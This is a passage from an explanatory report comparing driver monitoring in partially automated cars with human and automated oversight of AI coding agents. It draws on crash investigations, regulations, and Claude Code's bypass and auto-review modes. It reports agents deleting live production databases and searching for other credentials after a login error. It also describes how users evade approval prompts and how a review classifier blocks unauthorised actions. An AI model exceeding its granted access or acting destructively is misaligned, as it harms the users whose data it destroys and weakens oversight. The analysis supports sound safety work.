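American crash reports are a poor basis for estimating how often cars crash while using partial automation. Federal rules don't require these systems to record data in a crash, so manufacturers often lack the information they need to report one, as NTSB (2026) pointed out after investigating the two fatal BlueCruise crashes. Crashes that nobody links to the system make it look safer than it is. The agency's investigations establish what happened in two cases, but not how often it happens. In both, someone was in the driver's seat, yet the records show no braking or steering by either the driver or the car before impact.

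### An attentive supervisor and a nominal one

A programmer who switches to bypass mode might argue that nothing is lost, because the prompts were going unread anyway. On Anthropic's figures, that is nearly true of the average tester. If a developer's safety case assumes the human catches 90% of dangerous commands, 1,000 out of 10,000 should get through. About 8,640 would get through with reviewers like Anthropic's testers, and all 10,000 would with no reviewer. About 85% of the protection the safety case assumed was therefore already missing before the programmer switched to bypass mode.

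However, the 13.6% catch rate is an average. It could mean that everyone reads about one prompt in seven, or that one person in seven reads everything and the others read nothing. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show which is true. If the second is closer to the truth, most users lose almost no protection when they turn on bypass mode, while the careful minority lose nearly all of theirs.

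A developer therefore has to estimate the value of attentive supervision separately from that of supervision in name only. Counting every approval as a human check overstates users' current protection, but applying the testers' 13.6% to everyone understates what attentive users lose by turning the prompts off.

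## How developers can detect missing supervision

Developers can measure only signs of attention, so they have to infer from a signal whether the person is paying attention and then decide how to respond. For example, when a steering wheel registers no pull for 15 seconds, the software infers that the driver has let go and gives a warning, as the developer programmed it to. The software can misinterpret an accurate signal, and the developer can choose a response that is too harsh for the evidence even when the inference is reasonable.

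### Sensors in the car

Carmakers use several kinds of driver monitoring, often together:

| Sensor | What it measures | How that differs from attention |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Turning force on the wheel | A driver can hold the wheel without watching the road, or watch the road with a grip too light to register |
| Touch sensing | Contact between a hand and the wheel | A hand can stay in place while the driver daydreams |
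| Head tracking | Which way the face points | The eyes can move while the head stays still |
| Eye tracking | Which way the eyes point | The driver may look at the road without taking it in |
| Drowsiness detection | Drooping eyelids or erratic steering | A driver who is wide awake can still ignore the road |

Steering-wheel torque is the weakest of these signals. In a Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, that the NTSB investigated earlier, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected torque from the driver for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of the time. That figure doesn't show whether his hands were off the wheel or resting on it lightly, or where he was looking.

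Torque sensors also produce frequent warnings. The NTSB cites a study of everyday driving in which people using systems that required hands on the wheel got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. Warnings this common can remind drivers to hold the wheel, but they can't identify the few who have decided to stop supervising.

BlueCruise did not always use all of the 2022 Mach-E's sensors. In hands-required mode, the car monitored both steering torque and gaze. In hands-free mode, it needed torque only to switch the system on, then relied on the camera. Ford's drowsiness detector looked for variation in the driver's steering, so the car had no way to detect a sleepy driver while BlueCruise was steering.

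### Two drivers rated attentive

The BlueCruise crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia in 2024 killed three people. Neither Ford driver used a defeat device. One was distracted, and the other was impaired and probably distracted. Yet the monitoring systems in both cars rated the driver as attentive for the last five seconds before impact.

Ford's software sorted the driver's gaze into zones, such as the windshield, the side windows and the central screen, and counted the driver as attentive only when they looked at the windshield. The car alerted drivers who looked elsewhere for five seconds, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count.

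In the last five seconds, the San Antonio driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and glanced at the road for 0.4 seconds or less after each look. None of his looks at the screen came close to the five-second limit, so the car gave no alert. The software classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It had measured his gaze correctly but restarted its count every time he glanced at the road. The pattern was much clearer over a longer period. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

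The car also took one photograph of him, two seconds before the crash. The gaze data show that he was looking at the screen at that moment, but someone who saw only the photograph might think he was falling asleep, because his left eye appeared closed and his right eye partly open. Lowered eyes can look much like drowsy ones. His own account was also unreliable. According to Ford's notes of a conversation two weeks later, he said he had definitely been paying attention to the road and did not recall the car's two alerts.

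Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, has a stricter test for cars seeking its top rating. The monitoring system must alert drivers who look away for three seconds, and must also detect repeated glances away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count.

These rules might not have saved the Honda's driver. If the Ford driver never looked at the road for two full seconds at a time, his total would have reached 10 seconds at about the time of the second alert, eight seconds before the crash. But he did receive an alert then, and it didn't keep his eyes on the road. If he did look at the road for two seconds between the alerts, the count would have restarted and might not have reached 10 again until just before impact. Even so, under the stricter rules the system would have recorded his state more accurately than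 "attentive".

The Philadelphia crash exposed a different gap, which is that the software could track the direction of a driver's gaze but could not tell what the driver was looking at. The car alerted the driver for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the software recorded her gaze as directed at the windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence, but the camera's single photograph showed her holding a partly visible rectangular object. NTSB investigators put a test driver in the same model, in the same posture, and had him look at a phone held in his line of sight to the road. The software consistently recorded that he was looking at the windshield.

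The driver's blood test found cannabis as well as alcohol. The monitoring couldn't detect impairment, but there were other signs of a possible problem. It was 3:16 a.m., she was driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and the car had just alerted her for looking away. None of these shows that a driver is drunk, but together they might have justified more caution than the camera's rating did.

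### The board's findings and Ford's reply

The NTSB concluded that both drivers had enough opportunity to see and avoid the stopped vehicles, and that their failure to respond was the probable cause of each crash. It also found that Ford's monitoring did not deal effectively with distraction, because brief glances reset the timer, and that the system would have let the Philadelphia driver use her phone without an alert. The NTSB said the United States urgently needed performance standards for driver monitoring.

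The board recommended that Ford's new cars track short glances over a longer period, distinguish the road from objects in front of it, and time their alerts to minimise how long drivers look away. It also asked NHTSA to require all new cars with partial driving automation to have monitoring that can do these things. The board gave Ford some credit for monitoring both torque and gaze, which it considered better than relying on torque alone.

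Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to ArcaMax. She called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents" and said Ford would seriously consider the recommendations.

The statement about alcohol is misleading for the San Antonio crash, because the NTSB ruled out intoxication of the Ford driver. The Honda's driver was impaired, and his drinking may explain why he had stopped in the lane, but not why the Ford hit him. According to Shepardson's report for Reuters, Ford made the narrower and accurate point that the Mach-E driver was impaired in one of the two crashes.

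Ford's point about defects doesn't answer the board's criticism either. The monitoring seems to have worked as Ford designed it, but the board found the design inadequate. CBT News reports that the board concluded the crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise.

### Signals from coding agents

The maker of a coding agent can tell for certain whether a session is in bypass mode, because the permission mode is a setting. The mode alone doesn't show whether the agent is running in a container. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes logs from OpenAI's Codex that record both the approval policy and the sandbox mode at the start of each session. Together, these two settings help developers distinguish an isolated experiment from an unsupervised agent on an ordinary laptop.

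Developers can also use logs to detect standing permissions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can log whether each permission decision came from a person, a settings file or a script that ran automatically. If an agent runs 400 commands in a session and a person approves 12 of them, most of the commands ran under the user's standing permissions, even if the session started in the ordinary manual mode.

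The speed of an approval is some evidence of whether the user read the request. Claude Code's optional traces record the time spent waiting for a permission decision separately from the time spent running the command, according to Anthropic's monitoring documentation. A user who approves a long, unfamiliar command in a third of a second can't have read it. A slow approval is much weaker evidence that the user did read it, because they may have been away from the computer. If an add-on clicks the approval button, the log may attribute its clicks to the user.

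Developers can also measure how long an agent works without human input, though Anthropic calls the length of a turn an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model, or an agent that splits a job among several helpers, can do more unsupervised work in a shorter turn. But a six-hour run may be safe if it takes place in a container with automated review.

Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean worse supervision. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have become less watchful, or the agent may have given them less to correct. To find out which, someone would have to check how many of the agent's remaining mistakes the staff caught.

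Much of this detailed record goes to the customer, not the developer. A company that uses Claude Code has to turn on the export and choose where the data goes. Its security team may then know that a programmer approves everything within a second, while Anthropic may not.

### What developers cannot see

Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, when an employee saw a post by the driver on an owners' forum. It learned about the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB, a month after that crash. Both cars had been sending Ford data about the driver's gaze, through a programme that covers a limited number of randomly chosen vehicles. In San Antonio the last record came six seconds before the crash. But Ford's data programmes did not transmit signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, so Ford could not tell from its record of a driver looking away that anyone had died.

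The San Antonio car's BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the crash, though it should have stored forward-facing images and the system's view of the vehicle ahead. Ford suggested that the module had lost power. The NTSB wants regulators to require cars with partial driving automation to record more data and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.

Developers have trouble detecting missing supervision when customers build their own agents. These agents send requests to a model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests into one session. It can see that an agent asked to delete a file, but not that the agent had been running for nine hours or that nobody had answered its last 40 questions.

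The language model that classified about a million agent actions in Anthropic's sample had to classify each one separately. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. When Anthropic checked a selection by hand, the model's classifications of "no human involved" were nearly always right, but it sometimes classified actions as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also be too low, because an agent that appears unsupervised may only be drafting changes for a programmer to approve in the morning.

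Some customers also arrange for the developer to keep less data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes one arrangement in which the company does not store prompts or responses after returning an answer. Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, normally require 30 days of storage, but the stored data stays with the cloud provider when customers use them through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform. AWS's *Data retention* describes a Bedrock mode in which Amazon neither stores requests and responses nor shares them with the model's developer.

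Users of Claude Code can also turn off its usage reporting. In August 2025, it was off by default for people who used the model through Bedrock or Google's Vertex, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. A count based on these reports would therefore have missed many corporate users, who might supervise their agents quite differently from everyone else.

The developer of a downloadable model may be unable to see how it is used, because the model is a file on the user's own computer and sends no data back. The maker of the program that runs the model might collect data, but a user can choose a program that collects none.

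### The cost in privacy

Better detection usually requires observing the user more closely. A cabin camera has to monitor a driver's face for the whole trip to find the few seconds that matter. A carmaker can limit the intrusion by analysing the images in the car and sending out only the result. For example, the gaze data that Ford received from the two crash cars consisted of the date and time, speed, odometer reading, whether the driver's eyes were on the road and whether the car had given an alert.

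The Philadelphia crash shows what such a summary can lose. The gaze data recorded a driver looking through the windshield, but the photograph showed the object in her hand and led investigators to test the monitoring. If the car had saved only its monitoring results, the mistake would probably have stayed hidden. The crash triggered a single photograph, which is much less intrusive than storing video of every trip. But a carmaker that keeps images only from crashes can't check its monitoring this way on trips that end safely.

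Drivers must agree to share data with Ford when they first activate BlueCruise, although owners can later opt out and keep using the system. Someone who borrows the car may never see the request. Ford removes identifying details before analysing the data in bulk, but the NTSB notes that the company can still link individual vehicles to their records for an investigation.

A log of a coding session can be just as revealing, because it may contain a company's unreleased code, passwords or customer records. By default, the traces that Claude Code exports leave out the text of prompts and the details of commands. A company can still find out which permission mode someone used and how quickly they approved a request, but it needs the command details to find out whether a command was dangerous. Even the times alone would let an employer compare how quickly programmers respond, so a record kept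 for safety could easily be used to measure productivity.

Stored logs create risks of their own. The newsletter meshintelligence, in *Who Reads Your Prompts*, lists subpoenas, security breaches and misuse by insiders. The amount at stake grows with time: transcripts of local Claude Code sessions that a company can retrieve through Anthropic's compliance service last six years by default. (Holding such records can also affect a developer's legal position, which is a later subject.)

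Respecting privacy can make the evidence less representative. When Anthropic compared harmful actions under manual approval and automated review, it used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. This restriction is sensible, but companies with the most sensitive systems may be the least willing to share data, and missing supervision could do the most damage in those systems.

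### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a carmaker monitors 10,000 drives, and nobody is supervising the car in 50 of them. Its detector is good. It flags 95% of the unsupervised drives and wrongly flags only 2% of the supervised ones. Rounded to whole drives, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised drives | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Supervised drives | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
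| All drives | 247 | 9,753 | 10,000 |

Only 48 of the 247 alarms, or about 19%, are true. If the carmaker banned every driver it flagged, it would ban about four attentive drivers for each one who had stopped supervising. The detector classifies about 98% of all drives correctly, but supervised drives are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

More generally, let b be the share of drives that are unsupervised, d the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of supervised drives that it flags by mistake. The probability p that an alarm is true is:

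p = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When unsupervised drives are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few unsupervised drives. Catching all 50 would raise the share of flagged drives that are actually unsupervised only from 19% to 20%. Halving the false alarm rate to 1% would raise that share to 32%.

The same detector's alarms would be far more trustworthy where missing supervision is common. If a quarter of 10,000 coding sessions were unsupervised, it would produce 2,375 true alarms and 150 false ones, so 94% of its alarms would be true. To decide how severely to respond, a developer therefore needs to know both the detector's accuracy and roughly how common missing supervision is. Nobody has published a good estimate of how common it is for cars.

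A response is worthwhile when its expected benefit is greater than its expected harm. At p = 19%, acting on an alarm has to do more than four times as much good when the alarm is true as it does harm when the alarm is false. An audible warning easily meets this threshold because it may wake a sleeping driver and only briefly annoys an attentive one. A permanent ban might not meet it, because a ban after a false alarm takes the feature away from someone who did nothing wrong, and a ban doesn't help a driver who needs to brake in the next three seconds.

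This favours a graded response, in which the developer starts with a warning and keeps harsher measures for repeated alarms. Suppose the carmaker monitors all 247 flagged drivers on a second drive, everyone behaves as before, and the detector's errors on the two drives are unrelated. About 45 of the unsupervised drivers and only four of the supervised ones would set off the detector again, so a second alarm would be right about 92% of the time.

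In practice, the errors would probably be related. If a driver's glasses cause a false alarm on Monday, they are likely to cause another on Tuesday. If half of the wrongly flagged drivers set off the detector again, there would be about 100 false second alarms alongside the 45 true ones, so only 31% of second alarms would be true. Before relying on repeated alarms, a developer should find out whether they come from repeated behaviour or a repeated error, perhaps by using a different sensor or having a person review the case.

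Even a small false alarm rate can also produce many false alarms. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that BlueCruise's users have driven a billion hands-free miles in five years. If the average drive were 20 miles, that would be 50 million drives, and a 2% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about a million of them. Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that Ford's planned second generation will handle merges and interchanges but still need a driver to supervise it, so the total will keep growing.

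The example is too optimistic because it assumes that the detector catches 95% of unsupervised drives whatever the reason. If 10 of the 50 unsupervised drivers used a defeat device and never set off an alarm, the detector would flag 38 of the other 40, along with the same 199 attentive drivers. An immediate ban would then punish people who had dozed off or picked up a phone, and many who had done nothing wrong, but nobody who had deliberately evaded detection.

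To find those 10 drivers, the developer has to compare signals that should agree, such as those from the steering wheel and the driver's seat, rather than wait for more alarms from the same sensor. If the wheel sensor detects a hand while the seat sensor detects nobody, at least one reading is wrong.

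## Warnings, lockouts and bans

When a car's software infers that nobody is watching the road, switching the system off at once could make things worse, because at 70 mph it would leave the steering to someone who has shown no sign of being ready to take over. Carmakers therefore program the car to try to regain the driver's attention first, then to stop, and only then to withhold the feature.

### From the first alert to a controlled stop

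If Autopilot's wheel sensor in the 2020 Tesla Model 3 detected no hands for a short time, the central display showed a grey icon, a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, a series of louder and more visible alarms followed. As a last resort, Autopilot slowed the car to a stop, switched itself off and stayed unavailable for the rest of the trip, according to IIHS.

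UN Regulation No. 171 sets time limits for a similar sequence. It covers driver control assistance systems, which are roughly SAE Level 2, and applies in the EU but not in the United States. The original 2024 text, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes, and lets the system start only when the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened. The Model Y that Consumer Reports drove with the driver's seat empty would not have met that last requirement.

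Counting from the moment the driver's eyes leave the road or hands leave the wheel, these are the latest times at which each step can begin:

| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is looking at the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
| Order to take control immediately | 13 seconds | None set |
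| Controlled stop | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

The limits apply above 10 km/h, and a carmaker may act sooner or skip steps. The five-second alert in Ford's 2022 Mach-E came as late as the regulation allows.

In 18 seconds, a car at 70 mph travels about a third of a mile. The Ford driver in San Antonio had a clear view of the stopped Honda for about 12 seconds. If he had looked away for all 12, the car would have hit the Honda before the regulation required it to begin stopping, so only the earlier alerts could have helped. A controlled stop mainly protects against a driver who stays asleep or unconscious, because it limits how long the car keeps going with nobody in charge.

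In fact he kept glancing back, which restarted Ford's count. The regulation allows the same problem because it also lets a car treat a driver as attentive again after as little as 0.2 seconds. It requires carmakers to have a strategy for repeated short glances away but sets no numerical limit, whereas Euro NCAP limits them to 10 seconds in any 30.

Stopping can also be dangerous. If a system can propose lane changes, the regulation requires its controlled stop on a highway to be capable of moving the car to a slower lane or an emergency lane, where that is possible and safe. A simpler system may stop in its lane, leaving the car standing in live traffic like the one the Mach-E hit. That is still better than driving on with a sleeping driver, but it is a poor response to someone who only needed a louder alert.

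Limits on hands-off driving are already loosening. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on elsewhere (ETSC, *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, 2026). ETSC, a European road safety group, calls the technology risky. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations, lists an April proposal that would let carmakers omit requests to hold the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. On those roads, cars would have to rely almost entirely on eye tracking to check that drivers are paying attention.

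### How long the lockout lasts

Under the 2024 text of Regulation 171, a car must lock the driver out at least when prolonged inattention has led to more than one controlled stop. The lockout lasts until the driver restarts the car. Carmakers can be stricter, but the regulation would allow a driver who slept through every alert and woke up in a stationary car to turn the system on again.

China's April 2026 draft of a mandatory standard is tougher. It would bar drivers from reactivating the system for a set period after their inattention causes a controlled stop, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026). The same penalty would apply to drivers who take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road more than a prescribed number of times, so a driver who always answers the alert just in time could still lose the feature.

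China's industry ministry released the standard around the end of June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). It covers systems that stay in one lane, change lanes or follow a navigation route. About 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have combined driving assistance, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*.

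The rules will reach drivers slowly. Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard* reports that new models would have 13 months from the start date to meet every requirement, and already approved models would have 25. The draft's time limits for alerts are close to the UN's. It also requires the system to stay off until the driver has completed training, which should help people who misunderstand the system but will not deter anyone who understands it and wants to sleep. Carmakers including Tesla's Shanghai company, BYD and BMW helped to write the standard. Their involvement makes the requirements more likely to be practical, but the companies also had reasons to keep them mild.

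### What reminders teach drivers

The best evidence on how drivers respond to escalating alerts comes from the IIHS and MIT study of Autopilot. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month. Together they covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The cars gave 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and only 72 warnings, about 2%, escalated.

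Over the month the drivers got better at stopping the alarms. Between the first and fourth weeks, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number of escalations fell by 64%. But the drivers also looked away from the road more, took both hands off the wheel more and did more unrelated things in the seconds around each alert, so the fall in escalations does not show that they were paying more attention. After an alert ended, they let go of the wheel sooner than they had at first.

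Alexandra Mueller, the study's lead author, concluded that escalating reminders are "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", but that better safeguards must ensure the change produces more attentive driving. That seems right, and it is a reason for developers not to judge a safeguard by how seldom it escalates. The exact size of the fall is less certain because, with only 14 drivers and 72 escalations, one person's habits could change the figure a lot.

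One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 escalations that ended in a lockout, and 10 of the 14 drivers were never locked out. Losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip evidently did not stop that driver from ignoring the alarms on later trips, though a longer suspension might have. But IIHS does not report why the driver let the alarms run, and someone who was curious about what would happen needs a different response from someone who kept falling asleep.

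A rule that counted every first reminder, instead of waiting for an escalation, would have caught more of the people who had learned the timing. But such a rule is fair only if the sensor is good, and with this car it would also have punished many drivers who had done nothing wrong. In about half the alerts, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

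The companion study of Volvo's Pilot Assist is less useful as a test of reminders. One of its three groups drove after Volvo had updated the reminders, and that group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system. But the researchers had also begun recruiting only people who drove a lot on highways, and they could not say whether the software explained any difference between the groups.

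### Safeguard ratings and a recall

IIHS began rating the safeguards on partial driving automation in March 2024. Of the first 14 systems, from nine carmakers, it rated none good, one acceptable (Teammate on the Lexus LS), two marginal and 11 poor, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). To earn a good rating, a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hand position and give visual and audible alerts when the driver's attention leaves the road, among other requirements.

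The ratings are based on design. A car with a poor rating may have attentive owners, and no crash data yet show that a better rating means fewer crashes. The ratings still show what carmakers left out, because monitoring both hands and eyes was already possible in 2024. IIHS also says there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. If so, a driver who is locked out for refusing to supervise loses some convenience but is probably no less safe.

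Tesla's recall of about 2 million vehicles in December 2023 was a larger test of whether stricter checks work. An over-the-air update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on Autosteer (the steering part of Autopilot) or used it away from highways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

NHTSA soon doubted that this was enough. In April 2024 the agency opened a query into the recall, citing its own preliminary tests and crashes in cars that already had the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

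The crashes are weak evidence that the update failed, because some of the 2 million cars would crash with Autopilot on even if the update had halved the risk. To learn whether it worked, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile with Autopilot on, before and after the update, on similar roads. Opening a query also does not mean the agency has found that a recall failed. But NHTSA's point about opting in does not depend on crash counts.

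### Tesla's looser checks

Tesla has tightened some checks and relaxed others. In 2024 it began to rely mainly on the cabin camera when FSD was on, so drivers no longer had to keep nudging the wheel if the camera showed their eyes on the road. There is a good case for this change, because the nudging had annoyed many drivers who were already holding the wheel, and others had learned to satisfy the sensor without looking up.

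Phone use is harder to defend. In December 2025 Elon Musk wrote that the latest version of FSD would let drivers text, "depending on context of surrounding traffic". Nearly every US state bans texting while driving, even if the car allows it. Musk's condition makes some sense because the car is less likely to hit anyone after a mistake in light traffic, but a clear view ahead did not help the San Antonio driver while he was looking at a screen.

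Tesla still describes the driver's job more strictly than this. Claims Journal reports that the company has said Autopilot and FSD both require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, while many Tesla drivers say the systems let them take their hands off for extended periods. A driver who notices the difference will probably go by what the car allows.

The cabin message that Krishnamoorthi criticised, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", also fits badly with that description. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* argues that the car should instead pull over and require hands on the wheel, and that Tesla designed the monitoring "around keeping the feature on, not around keeping the driver awake".

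A drowsy person steering without help may drift off the road, so FSD could well be the safer choice for the next few minutes. That is a reason to keep FSD on until the driver can stop, and the message could direct the driver to the next rest area. "Stay focused with FSD" suggests carrying on. Regulation 171, which does not bind Tesla in the United States, requires "appropriate countermeasures" when a long period without driver input suggests that the driver has disengaged, and gives drowsiness detection as an example.

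### Banning modified software

The American company comma.ai sells a device that adds automated steering and speed control to ordinary cars. The device runs openpilot, whose source code is public. Tesla decides what driver behavior its own software allows, but comma.ai cannot stop other people from publishing modified versions of openpilot, including ones without driver monitoring.

comma.ai's published safety rules prohibit developers of modified versions of its software from disabling or weakening driver monitoring. Developers who break the rules risk a ban from the company's servers, and so do their users. The risk to users means that a developer who removes the monitoring has less to offer them.

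Because the software runs on the device in the car, a banned driver can lose the company's online services and still drive with no monitoring. The car also stops sending data to the company, which can then no longer observe that driver. A ban like this can discourage people from distributing unsafe versions and make clear that the company does not endorse them, but it does not make drivers watch the road. Tesla can do more to an individual driver because it can remotely suspend the feature itself.

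### Labels, administrators and usage limits

Coding agents have no equivalent of the controlled stop and hardly need one, because an agent that pauses at a permission prompt is safe to leave unattended, apart from anything it has started running. The agents' makers instead try to discourage users from turning the prompts off, or let someone else forbid it.

The mildest measure is to put a warning in the option's name. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the word "dangerously" in the name of the option that removes approval prompts, though OpenAI's Codex also accepts the joking shorthand "yolo", which weakens the warning. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions still began in bypass mode. The share might have been higher with a blander name, but a warning is unlikely to deter people who have read it many times and have never seen anything go wrong.

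A company that uses Claude Code can disable bypass mode for its staff through central settings that individual programmers cannot override, and Codex lets administrators restrict which approval policies people may choose. Such lockouts suit the problem well because the company whose database is at risk decides whether anyone may work without approval prompts. It can also allow bypass mode only for work that runs in containers.

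Blocking bypass mode closes only one way to remove supervision if the administrator leaves broad standing permissions in place. Many users also have no administrator. Agents deleted the live databases of Jason Lemkin and Jer Crane, both founders working on their own projects with no security department to overrule them.

Usage limits affect unattended work only indirectly. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, starting at the end of August, partly because some people were running Claude Code in the background around the clock. Anthropic wanted to ration computing capacity rather than enforce supervision, and it expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

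A weekly usage limit reduces the amount of work an agent can do unsupervised. A programmer who supervises an agent for eight hours a day, five days a week, uses 40 hours, while one who runs it all week uses 168. A 40-hour cap would not affect the first programmer and would cut the second one's use by about three-quarters. But it would not stop anyone from using all 40 hours overnight with approval prompts off, and it would interrupt a careful programmer who worked a 41st hour. A weekly limit also offers little protection against a single bad command, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds.

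### Do irritating checks backfire?

The main objection to all these measures is that they annoy people into getting around them. The Autopilot Buddy, the add-ons that click Antigravity's prompts and the bypassed machine guards in German factories all suggest that annoyance matters.

Whether a stricter check backfires depends on how many people it annoys into cheating, how many it brings back to supervising, and how dangerous each group is when not supervising. Suppose 200 of 1,000 drivers are not supervising under a mild check. A stricter one brings back 100 of them but irritates 30 attentive drivers into fitting defeat devices, so the number of unsupervised drivers falls to 130. The stricter check still does harm overall if each of those 30 drivers adds more than about 3.3 times the danger that each of the 100 posed before. That is possible, since a driver with a working defeat device gets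 no alerts and may go to sleep.

Nobody has measured these numbers for cars, but the effort and danger involved in cheating give some idea of the balance. A driver has to buy or make a device, fit it and risk lives, so mild irritation probably leads few people to cheat. A programmer often has to change only one setting, and the harm is usually to data. Adding prompts is therefore much more likely to backfire for coding agents than adding alerts is for cars, especially when there are hundreds of prompts and nearly all are for harmless commands.

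Developers can also make a check less irritating without making it less strict. Half of the alerts in the Autopilot study interrupted people who had a hand on the wheel. If a camera confirms that their eyes are on the road, the system can skip the alert and reserve it for drivers who are looking down. Regulation 171 does this in a limited way by allowing five extra seconds before a hands-on request when the driver is watching the road.

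Fewer false alerts would remove one reason to cheat, but people would still buy the plastic heads on sale in 2026. A driver who is watching the road has no use for a fake face unless the camera keeps misreading their eyes. Most buyers presumably want to look at something else, so they would want to avoid even accurate alerts.

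## Replacing the human check with another safeguard

A programmer who turns off permission prompts often just wants a long job to finish without stopping. The AI system's developer can offer that if another safeguard replaces the human check. The safety case then no longer claims that a person is checking, and needs evidence that the replacement works.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox limits what a program can access. OpenAI's Codex runs in one by default. The agent can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has to ask before it uses the network or writes anywhere else. If it tries to delete a database hosted by another company, the sandbox blocks the attempt, even if nobody has noticed that the command is dangerous.

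The sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it, so an agent can still ruin the project it is working on, although a programmer who keeps earlier versions can restore it. Sandboxes are also inconvenient. According to Anthropic, the user has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users of OpenAI's Codex react to such restrictions by switching to full access, while others write rules that let whole classes of commands run outside the sandbox.

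### Checking each action

Under automated review, Claude Code first sorts the agent's actions by how much harm they could do. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. Edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later, also run immediately. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model used only to allow or block them.

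The classifier makes a quick first pass that errs towards blocking, then a slower second pass over the actions it flagged. Anthropic tried this on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions. The first pass alone would have wrongly blocked about 850 of them, and adding the second pass reduced that to about 40.

The classifier sees the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision. It judges whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the classifier blocked the agent when it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic's list of actions to block also includes searching for other credentials after a login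 error, which is roughly how the deletion at PocketOS began.

Automated review also suspends very broad standing permissions, such as a rule that allows every Python command. Otherwise the commands most able to cause damage would run without review.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If a script started the job and nobody is there to ask, Claude Code ends the job. Users may well read a prompt that follows several blocks more carefully than the 200th routine one, since they know that something has gone wrong, but Anthropic gives no catch rate for these prompts.

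### From an option to the default

Anthropic launched automated review on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presents it as a middle ground between constant permission prompts and no prompts, and still recommends using it in isolated environments. In their account of how it works, Anthropic's engineers wrote that it was meant for people who would otherwise skip permission prompts, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. They called it "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action.

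The feature became available to all users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which Hall (2026) confirmed that day in *PSA*. On 22 October Anthropic announced that the feature would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week. According to Anthropic's current documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions with the feature on for every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use the configuration for US health-privacy law.

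In about five months, a feature built mainly for people who had given up on supervision became the default even for people who still supervised. The evidence about ordinary users had changed in that time, especially with the experiment in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and automated review stopped 89%. The default makes sense if most users are like those testers, but a careful reviewer now has to change the setting back.

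The new default also does the least for the users who most need it, because those who had already made bypass mode their default keep it and see at most one message offering to switch.

### How strong is the evidence?

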